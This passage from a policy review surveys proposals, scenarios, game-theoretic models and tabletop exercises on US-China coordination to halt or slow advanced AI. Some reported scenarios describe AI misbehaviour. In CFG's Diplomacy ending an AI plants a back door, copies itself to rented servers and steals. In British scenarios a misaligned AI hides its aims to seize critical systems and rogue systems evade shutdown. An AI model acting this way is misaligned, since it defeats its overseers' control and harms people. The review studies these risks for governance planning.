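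They say their view assumes that countries could agree on and enforce a long halt, that dangerous AI will arrive within years or decades, that alignment is hard, and that defences will often fail against AI-assisted attacks, especially biological ones. They expect both governments to eventually recognise AI's importance.

Their ranking depends most on the assumption that nobody wins a race. They think superintelligence would probably be misaligned whether America or China built it, and would then cause extinction. If alignment turns out to be manageable, the national project looks less reckless than it does in the table.

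The authors say little about likelihood. They expect events to somewhat resemble the futures they describe, and say they wouldn't have concentrated on one they thought very unlikely. So the two authors, who favour a halt, consider it likely enough to be worth preparing for, which is a fairly low standard.

### What a halt would ask of governments

In November 2025 the same MIRI team drafted a treaty for the halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a much fuller version of what *AI 2040* calls Plan S. The US and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. Other powerful states could join the council later, but the team wants to keep it small because each extra member would make the rules harder to change.

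The coalition has to include more countries than its two leaders, the United States and China. The drafters estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before someone else did. They expect nearly all other states to join, either for security and access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions.

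The coalition would begin by restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside it. If one of those states still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then disrupt the work in other ways. This makes the low risk of war in MIRI's table harder to accept, at least for the first years of a halt, when some government might test whether the two superpowers were committed to it.

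The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. Some models that existed in 2025 were already above the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous and they think guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low.

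Under a second limit, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Roughly calculated, 16 of them running at half that speed would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. A small unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval, but could hardly complete a banned one.

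That protection would weaken if AI methods kept improving. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100) and would escape monitoring altogether. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

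The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They want to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would interview these people, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide other information. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors question their scientists about their ideas.

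The drafters concede that the political will for all this does not exist. As of mid-2025, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The drafters believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. This argument is weaker because governments don't agree on the 10% figure. A leader could also accept the figure but doubt that the other side would keep its word. The drafters also propose a gradual route, which starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds stricter rules as support grows.

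They also acknowledge that the treaty might not last long enough. Leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

Delay also makes the plan harder to carry out. The plan limits training far more than use, so it would come too late once somebody had trained an AI that could do much of AI research by itself. Governments would then have to control how people run existing models, which the drafters call more invasive. According to the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A treaty designed around the models of 2025 may already need stricter rules on use.

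### How much cooperation officials think possible by 2030

The British government publishes scenarios so that departments can test their policies. It began in 2023 with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote the scenarios and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty. Global cooperation is another of the six, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for it. The office did not include estimates of likelihood.

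| Scenario | AI capability | Cooperation | Relations between states in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Rivalry and trade controls, but no serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | American and Chinese blocs, with conflict in East Asia |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Shared safety standards that only some countries follow |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Most countries depend on a few foreign AI suppliers |
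| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | An AI arms race as tense as the Cold War |

Only the Augmented Growth scenario has common standards. After accidents and malicious attacks pushed governments to act, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries) agreed on safety rules for the most capable systems. Compliance elsewhere is partial, and governments increasingly suspect that some countries are evading the rules. The office added this scenario in 2026 to balance risks with opportunities, so its inclusion doesn't mean officials had come to think cooperation was more likely.

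The scale itself may be more informative. It covers the range of outcomes that the office considered plausible for 2030. Even at the top score of 5, military competition over AI continues while countries agree on governance standards, so an agreed slowdown or halt would fall outside the range. This is the closest the exercise comes to judging likelihood, and it suggests that the larger agreements are unlikely by 2030.

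Cooperation also scores lowest where AI is most capable. In Take-Off, a misaligned AI has gained control of critical systems, but officials dismiss the warnings because they are racing China and the AI is good at hiding its aims. The agreement would matter most in this scenario, where the race has made it hardest to reach. But capability alone doesn't determine cooperation, since Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI and opposite scores for cooperation.

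*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) treats cooperation as a possible government response to its scenarios, not as one of the variables that define them. The report grew out of a one-day workshop held in March 2025 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, and from the 30 resulting combinations picked five that illustrated neglected dangers.

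Three of the five scenarios call for international cooperation, but for different reasons. In "Hypercompetition", two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, and cooperation is meant to prevent a war between them. In "Hyperpower", a single country or company controls one, and other countries need some assurance that it will serve everybody. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the superintelligence, so the only useful agreement is one that stops anyone from building it, and governments have to reach that agreement before the scenario begins.

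This arrangement helps officials see what an agreement would be for. But they learn little from it about how rivals would come to want one, because the scenarios describe the problem and leave the response to the reader.

### The endings that include a deal

CFG, the European think tank whose method the first section described, spends more time on how a deal comes about. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer or several lead the field. The US and China agree to restrain AI in three of the ten endings, both of those in "Diplomacy" and one in "Arms race". In a fourth, they and the EU pass matching laws against publishing powerful open-weight models, but wider cooperation fails.

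In Diplomacy, a user tells an AI system called Nova to make money quickly. Nova finds a back door that it left in its developer's systems months earlier, copies itself to rented servers and starts stealing and swindling. It makes about $140,000 before the developer and the US military's cyber command shut the copies down. The sum is trivial, but anyone can understand what happened. Politicians had ignored alarming research papers the year before, but within months of the incident governments hold a summit and agree to pool money for alignment research.

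The US-China agreement comes in 2029, after an American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. The company asks both governments to ban models above a certain level of ability, including those that companies use only internally. The two presidents refuse to stop development at home because each fears falling behind. They agree instead to stop companies releasing more capable models to the public, and to ban open-weight models trained with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Each country can check this fairly easily because a public release is hard to hide, but the race continues inside the laboratories.

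The two endings then diverge more because of alignment research than diplomacy. In "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect when a model is deceiving them, and soon find a way to prevent it from scheming. A treaty follows in late 2031. It requires companies to get a licence to build advanced AI, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and pay a 25% tax that the member countries share. Each year the members can raise the limit on AI capability by a supermajority vote.

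In "Unstable pause", developers switch to models whose reasoning people can't read. The ban on releases keeps the strongest models away from universities and foreign safety institutes, which must test their ideas on weaker ones. Alignment research falls behind while military work continues. In July 2031 a new American president allows a one-year trial of AI researchers in secure government data centres, and China does the same within days. The agreement slows the spread of dangerous AI but also obstructs some of the research that was meant to make a longer pause worthwhile.

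The deal in Arms race results from fear of war, not from an AI accident. In July 2028 China, which is losing the race, proposes that both countries pause military AI and links the offer to Taiwan. The US refuses because nobody could verify compliance. A month later, in the ending "Hot war", China invades Taiwan. In the ending "Multipolar world", it instead blockades the island and threatens nuclear escalation, and the US agrees to pause some military AI programmes. Compliance is still no easier to verify, but fear of war makes an unverified deal look better than no deal. Auditors arrive only after the deal is made.

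CFG also describes a much worse incident that does not lead to such an agreement. In its "Take-off" scenario, terrorists create a virus with help from an AI model and release it at an airport. A lockdown contains the outbreak, though a few people die. Governments respond with controls on laboratories and investment in vaccines, and companies continue developing AI.

The scenarios differ here mainly because they start from different assumptions. The assumptions for Diplomacy include a crisis that brings countries together and public concern that moves governments, while those for Take-off include a race that overrides safety.

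### A lead first, and talks afterwards

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures that differ in whether the US and its allies keep their lead over China. In the first, America tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Democracies also adopt AI faster. Anthropic thinks these steps might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, America does not tighten the controls or stop the distillation, Chinese companies catch up or move ahead, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

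The paper's argument depends largely on chips. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American models were at least several months ahead when Anthropic wrote the paper, though it calls such estimates uncertain. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has both a commercial and a political interest in the policy.

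In the paper, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about AI safety, and expects them to go best when America has a large lead. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks democracies need the lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. Any agreement would therefore come after America has secured its lead, and Amodei's later call for pacing keeps that order.

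*AI 2040* also relies on an American lead to get China to negotiate, but in that scenario America offers to give up most of its lead. Anthropic's version gives China less reason to sign. A government that expects to stay a year or two behind might welcome help with safety, but it would probably hesitate to accept limits that kept it behind.

CFG's "Arms race" shows how a similar policy could go wrong. America tightens export controls and pulls ahead, and Chinese leaders fear that it will soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons, so they move against Taiwan while they still can. In this fictional scenario America also runs a secret military AI programme, which Anthropic does not propose. Still, a lead large enough to make China negotiate could also frighten it into doing something dangerous.

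Barnett and Scher would instead use a lead to pause. The disagreement depends on whether the first country to build superintelligence could control it. Anthropic thinks the political system behind the most advanced AI will shape how people use it, but the political system will not matter for long if MIRI's team is right about alignment.

### What other countries could do without the superpowers

The US and China may refuse to cooperate for years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that other governments use that time to lay the foundations of an agreement that the leading AI powers could join later. A coalition of middle powers, meaning states with some influence over AI through their markets, chip suppliers or diplomacy, could start this work without US or Chinese consent.

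CFG's Diplomacy suggests some such foundations. Before the Nova incident, Britain and Canada hold a summit on AI security. China is not formally invited, but leading Chinese researchers attend, and a working group starts developing ways to verify future treaties. After the incident, Britain's safety institute becomes the basis of an international one, and the EU promises 35% of the computing power in its new AI data centres to safety and security research. In Multipolar world, the EU and several neutral countries supply the auditors, because neither superpower would accept auditors from the other.

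These countries also have some economic power, because Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies make equipment and components needed to produce the best AI chips. But using that power against the US would be risky. In one ending of CFG's "Big AI" scenario, the EU tightens enforcement of its technology laws, and American AI companies suspend their services there. In "Arms race", the US government stops European manufacturers from selling chip-making tools to China without warning the EU. In the British scenarios, middle powers also have little influence once a few companies or countries control the best AI.

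Such a coalition is one of the easier agreements to imagine, because its members give up little and need nobody else's permission. On its own it would not slow the leading developers, because they would all be outside it. It could help later if some shock made the superpowers want an agreement quickly, because inspectors, tested methods and a draft text would already be available.

### Shared triggers and missing odds

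An alarming incident is the most common trigger for coordination in these studies. One leads to the standards in Augmented Growth and another to the summit in Diplomacy, and MIRI's team thinks an incident could lead to a halt. Other incidents change very little. In the British Open Frontier scenario, rogue AI systems gather resources and evade shutdown, but the world stays divided into hostile blocs. The airport attack in CFG's study leads to better biosecurity but no limits on AI.

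Nova probably works as a trigger because the AI itself is plainly at fault, so governments can't blame a rival state or deal with the problem by policing terrorists. The damage is also small enough for people to respond calmly, and officials and scientists from several countries have already met. Open Frontier has none of these advantages, since its states are already attacking one another's computers and fighting over chips.

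Fear of the other side is a less common trigger. It produces the truce in Multipolar world, and Anthropic hopes that a milder form of the same pressure will improve talks about safety. MIRI and CIGI put more weight on persuasion, hoping that leaders who understand the danger will act before anything goes wrong. None of the stories in which governments restrain AI relies on persuasion alone. That may only mean that a crisis makes a better story, but in CFG's version a $140,000 theft prompts the action that research papers had failed to bring about.

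The number of scenarios that contain an outcome does not show how likely it is. Three of CFG's ten endings contain a US-China deal, but this does not make the chance of a deal 30%. CIGI's organisers included a stall in AI progress even though they considered it unlikely. They considered superintelligence under human control very unlikely in the near term, but included it because some companies and governments are counting on it.

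An estimate would need at least two numbers that these studies do not give: the chance of a serious but survivable incident, and the chance that governments would respond to it with an agreement. Suppose the first is 60%. This route to an agreement then has a 6% chance if governments respond that way one time in ten, and a 30% chance if they do so half the time. Diplomacy and Take-off would look equally reasonable in either case.

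## Formal models of racing, restraint and deterrence

Game theorists write down what each side gains from every combination of choices, then work out what self-interested players would do. This shows which facts and beliefs an agreement depends on, but not how likely an agreement is.

### Two games in numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the rival does. A stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Its name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing, and the country choosing gets these payoffs:

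| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 2 |

Each country does best when both restrain themselves, with a payoff of 4, and worst when it restrains itself alone, with a payoff of 0. Racing gives it 3 if the rival restrains itself and 2 if the rival races, so each country should do whatever it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is better only if p is above 2/3. A government that is 60% sure its rival will restrain itself will therefore race, even though both governments would prefer joint restraint.

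The second game adds a temptation to cheat. Once the countries have signed an agreement, keeping it is worth 4 to each country, while cheating is worth 6 if undetected and 1 if detected. If the chance of detection is d, the expected value of cheating is 6(1 − d) + d, or 6 − 5d. This is less than 4 when d is above 40%, so inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation.

The 40% detection threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If undetected cheating brought lasting dominance worth 20, the required chance of detection would be about 84%. If a cheat still got 3 after being detected, the required chance would be 67%, even with the original payoff for undetected cheating. Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond.

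### Which beliefs lead to which game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is closer to a stag hunt. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

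In one model, two countries each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with fewer precautions. The first country to develop it receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents misuse, loss of control and war.

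A country that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings the cost c on itself. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is 2, joint caution is stable once they reach it, as in a stag hunt.

These payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival for caution to be the better choice. The chance that the rival is careful must exceed 1.6 divided by c, which is 80% when c is 2 and 10% when c is 16. If the rival is certain to accelerate, caution is not worthwhile at any value of c, because both countries suffer the loss anyway.

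Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that last feature. In their model, a country that pauses for safety is less likely to build superintelligence first but still can, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is below about 1.6 and face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each would pause even if it knew that the other was racing.

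Anthropic expects talks to go best when America is well ahead, but in this model a longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing. The rival may keep racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see a catastrophe as worse than they used to, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new safety institutes. These are evidence of worry, but they don't show that any government considers a catastrophe several times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

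People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this belief is also a reason not to race. If the advantage is decisive and states care most about survival, a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, structured as a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also recommend against racing, partly because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

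Neither argument would persuade a leader who expects a decisive advantage, thinks alignment is easy and believes rivals will not attack. For that leader, the race is still a prisoner's dilemma. One such leader is enough to start a race, because a cautious government that expects its rival to race will usually race too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks.

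### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model, on which many later ones build, where teams choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. With probability s the AI works, and otherwise there is a disaster.

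A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

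The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous in this model. More surprisingly, knowing rivals' capabilities can too. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, this level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to take such a risk.

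There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer when every team knows all the teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how much rivals invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they have incomplete information about those capabilities. Abraham and colleagues cite that paper as showing that changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which developers can learn more about a risky technology by waiting to use it.

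In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other. A team can learn how close the race is, but it cannot use that information to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one. The results on knowledge may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem against the openness that most coordination scenarios call for. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust that an agreement would need.

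### Rivals who can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two developers, each of which can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced developer stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both developers' profits. The developers in the model are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

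Progress raises a developer's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster above the safety level is constant. If this risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), all-out racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not, while the reverse is true if it is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits either can be stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

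Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both developers slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up about 5% a year in profit growth, so restraint can last only if it removes a risk of at least 5% a year. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up about 10% a year, and will do so for a while if the risk is higher than that. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, these thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, as well as reducing the danger directly.

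The leader also prefers to race if capabilities are already far beyond what safety research can handle. Developers would have to wait a long time for the research to catch up, and they would still be exposed to danger from the AI they have. Governments that put off an agreement may therefore find that neither side still wants one.

In this model, restraint is easier to sustain when rivals can see each other's progress. If each company's internal progress stays hidden for six months, a company that secretly speeds up while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can react. When the risk of disaster is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

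In this middle range, a developer is deterred from cheating by the threat that its rival will race forever after any violation. Abraham and colleagues use the same threat in a version of their model with many rounds, but the arrival of AGI ends their game, so a developer that cheats and reaches AGI first escapes later punishment. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI seems far away and if careful development yields more in the meantime. The numbers that gave a prisoner's dilemma above illustrate this, assuming each country picks one pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development must yield about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, it must yield 0.6 more. This counts against scenarios in which governments start to negotiate only when AGI is close.

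Two other models vary these assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a company that stops can never restart. The results depend on how fast rivals detect a stop and how rational they believe each other to be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that adding to the model risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

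### Promises when power is shifting

International rivals may also fear that one of them will soon become much stronger and then ignore its promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and any peaceful bargain gives each a share equal to its chance of winning a war. State B has a 60% chance today. Each side would lose 10 in a war, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to B. But state A is about to build a technology that will cut B's chance to 10%, and from then on B would get only 10 from peace. If B cares mainly about the long run, it does better by attacking now than by keeping the peace.

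A would promise B a permanent share of 55 to prevent this, because A would keep 45, while a war now would be worth only 40 − 10 = 30 to A. But once A has the technology, nothing makes it keep the promise. If the technology would only reduce B's chance of winning to 55%, B would do better to wait, since 55 is more than 50. The danger comes from a shift in power that is large compared with the cost of war. An agreement can remove this danger by preventing the shift, which is one reason to hold both sides to the same limit on AI capabilities, as in *AI 2040*.

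The political scientist James Fearon, whose earlier work helped establish the commitment problem as an explanation for war, doubts that AGI would shift power so much. In a chapter of the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect the country that finished second. To escape retaliation, the winner would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

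To disarm a nuclear rival, a country with an AGI lead would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same moment, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The rival could add decoys to make this harder. To stop retaliation, the leading country would need a defence against manoeuvring missiles, underwater drones and bombs that agents had already smuggled into its cities. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic lead from AGI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the fear of losing the race doesn't justify an arms race or a preventive attack.

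If Fearon is right, restraint is easier. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner takes 70% of the prize instead of all of it, the cost at which equally matched countries would pause regardless of what their rivals do falls from 8.9 to about 5.9. But a smaller winner's share would also weaken China's main reason to sign in *AI 2040*, because losing the race would matter less.

The argument covers conquest and coercion by states, and Fearon has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. The argument also helps only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND volume, points out that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for peace than what it can do. Leaders who believe that a rival is about to become invincible have the same reason to attack whether or not they are right.

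Sarah Kreps, in a third chapter, thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments are unsure what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. A slowdown would lengthen the uncertain period that worries Kreps, so it would need enough inspection to reduce the uncertainty.

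### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is supposed to work without promises. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it in March 2025, argue that a state won't tolerate a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Other states will therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has little reason to start. In the example above, B could keep its 60% chance by disabling A's technology, without fighting a full war.

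The threat has several levels. A state would begin by spying on the rival's developers. It might then secretly degrade the training of a model, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres would come next, followed by physical attacks on the data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think data centres are too hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build.

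"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the stand-off it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists by default and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. The paper doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work, because militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid and neither side could verify the other's compliance. But it also recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, to build them far from cities, to make clear how they would respond to a threat, and to accept inspections. MAIM therefore needs a fair amount of cooperation to stay stable, even though it starts without trust.

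The threat works only if states can tell what their rivals are doing, and Mueller expects outsiders to find it hard to track progress towards AGI precisely. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of running a dangerous project in a given year, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm 90% of the time when there is such a project and 10% of the time when there isn't. An alarm then has only about a one-in-three chance of being right (0.045 out of 0.14). A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but it might act too late if it waited for certainty.

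Hendrycks and colleagues considered this problem in their original paper. They think most AI companies would be easy to spy on, and they suggest that AI systems could eventually inspect a site and report only whether it complies with the rules, without revealing secrets. But companies have good reasons to improve their security, which would make spying less effective. Inspections would help more, but the suspected country would have to admit the inspectors.

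It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tolerate ordinary AI services and stop "destabilizing" projects, especially those in which AI does all the AI research. But companies hand over research to AI gradually, and two governments could disagree in good faith about when a project has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses that a state might face, but not which acts would trigger them, and they count defining such thresholds among the "wicked" problems that have no final solution.

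Secret sabotage may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack and limits the diplomatic damage. But a developer that blames a bug will try again. To discourage the next attempt, the attacker has to let the victim know it was sabotaged, and that makes retaliation more likely. Mueller makes the related point that states find it hard to deter attacks by threatening punishment when they can't identify the attacker.

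Mueller also gives reasons to doubt that this stand-off is the default. China might prefer to let America make the breakthroughs, steal or copy them, and put them to use faster, in which case sabotage would undermine its own plan. The US and China will both try to deter attacks on their AI industries by protecting them, threatening to retaliate or offering to share technology, and the better they succeed, the less MAIM restrains them. Attacking data centres inside a nuclear-armed country would also be very risky, so a threat to do so is believable only if the attacker fears the AI project even more. MAIM therefore explains why a race might provoke attacks better than it explains how rivals could keep the peace for years.

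### What the models leave out

Each country in these models is a single decision-maker. In reality, a president who faces an election may prefer a quick success to an agreement that brings benefits in ten years, and the next president may abandon the agreement. Roussel and colleagues list this simplification among the limits of their model. It is a serious limit because the threat of future racing restrains only players who care enough about the future.

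Most of the models also have only two players. Roussel and colleagues expect a third or fourth country to make a joint pause harder, as extra teams usually do in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also a two-player model, assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, while Fudenberg and Koh model companies without governments. Under a real agreement, governments would have to bargain with one another and control companies that have their own reasons to race.

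Nobody can measure the payoffs in these models, and leaders may weigh the same danger very differently. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of losing control above 10% if they thought the alternative was defeat.

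Researchers who try to estimate the numbers in these models have little evidence to use. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% chance of catastrophe on surveys, in which the median forecast for human extinction is often about 5%, but between 38% and 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Their results also depend on a parameter for how uncertain the technology is. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the level of harm at which two equal rivals would each pause, whatever the other did, from 8.9 times the value of winning to about 2.2 times. No survey or experiment shows which parameter value is closer to the truth.

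## Simulation games in which people play governments and AI companies

In a tabletop exercise, people play presidents, officials and company executives. They decide as they go how much they fear a rival and whether they trust it, whereas a formal model fixes in advance what each side wants. Armed forces have long used such games to train officers and think through wars, including nuclear war. Since 2017, several groups have adapted them to AI.

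### How a game runs

Intelligence Rising, a game from researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, usually has four teams. Two play governments, normally the US and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain the rules in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Each turn covers two years. A team picks two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible advances. Teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret.

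A facilitator then decides what happens by weighing each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, using some judgement and often rolling dice. An American team that tries to nationalise a company, for example, may have to pass a check representing opposition in Congress. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Another facilitator might have judged the odds differently, which would have changed the rest of the game.

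RAND's "Day After" exercises are shorter and have no opposing teams. Ten to 16 people typically spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Analysts later search the notes for the judgements that the players' advice depended on. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

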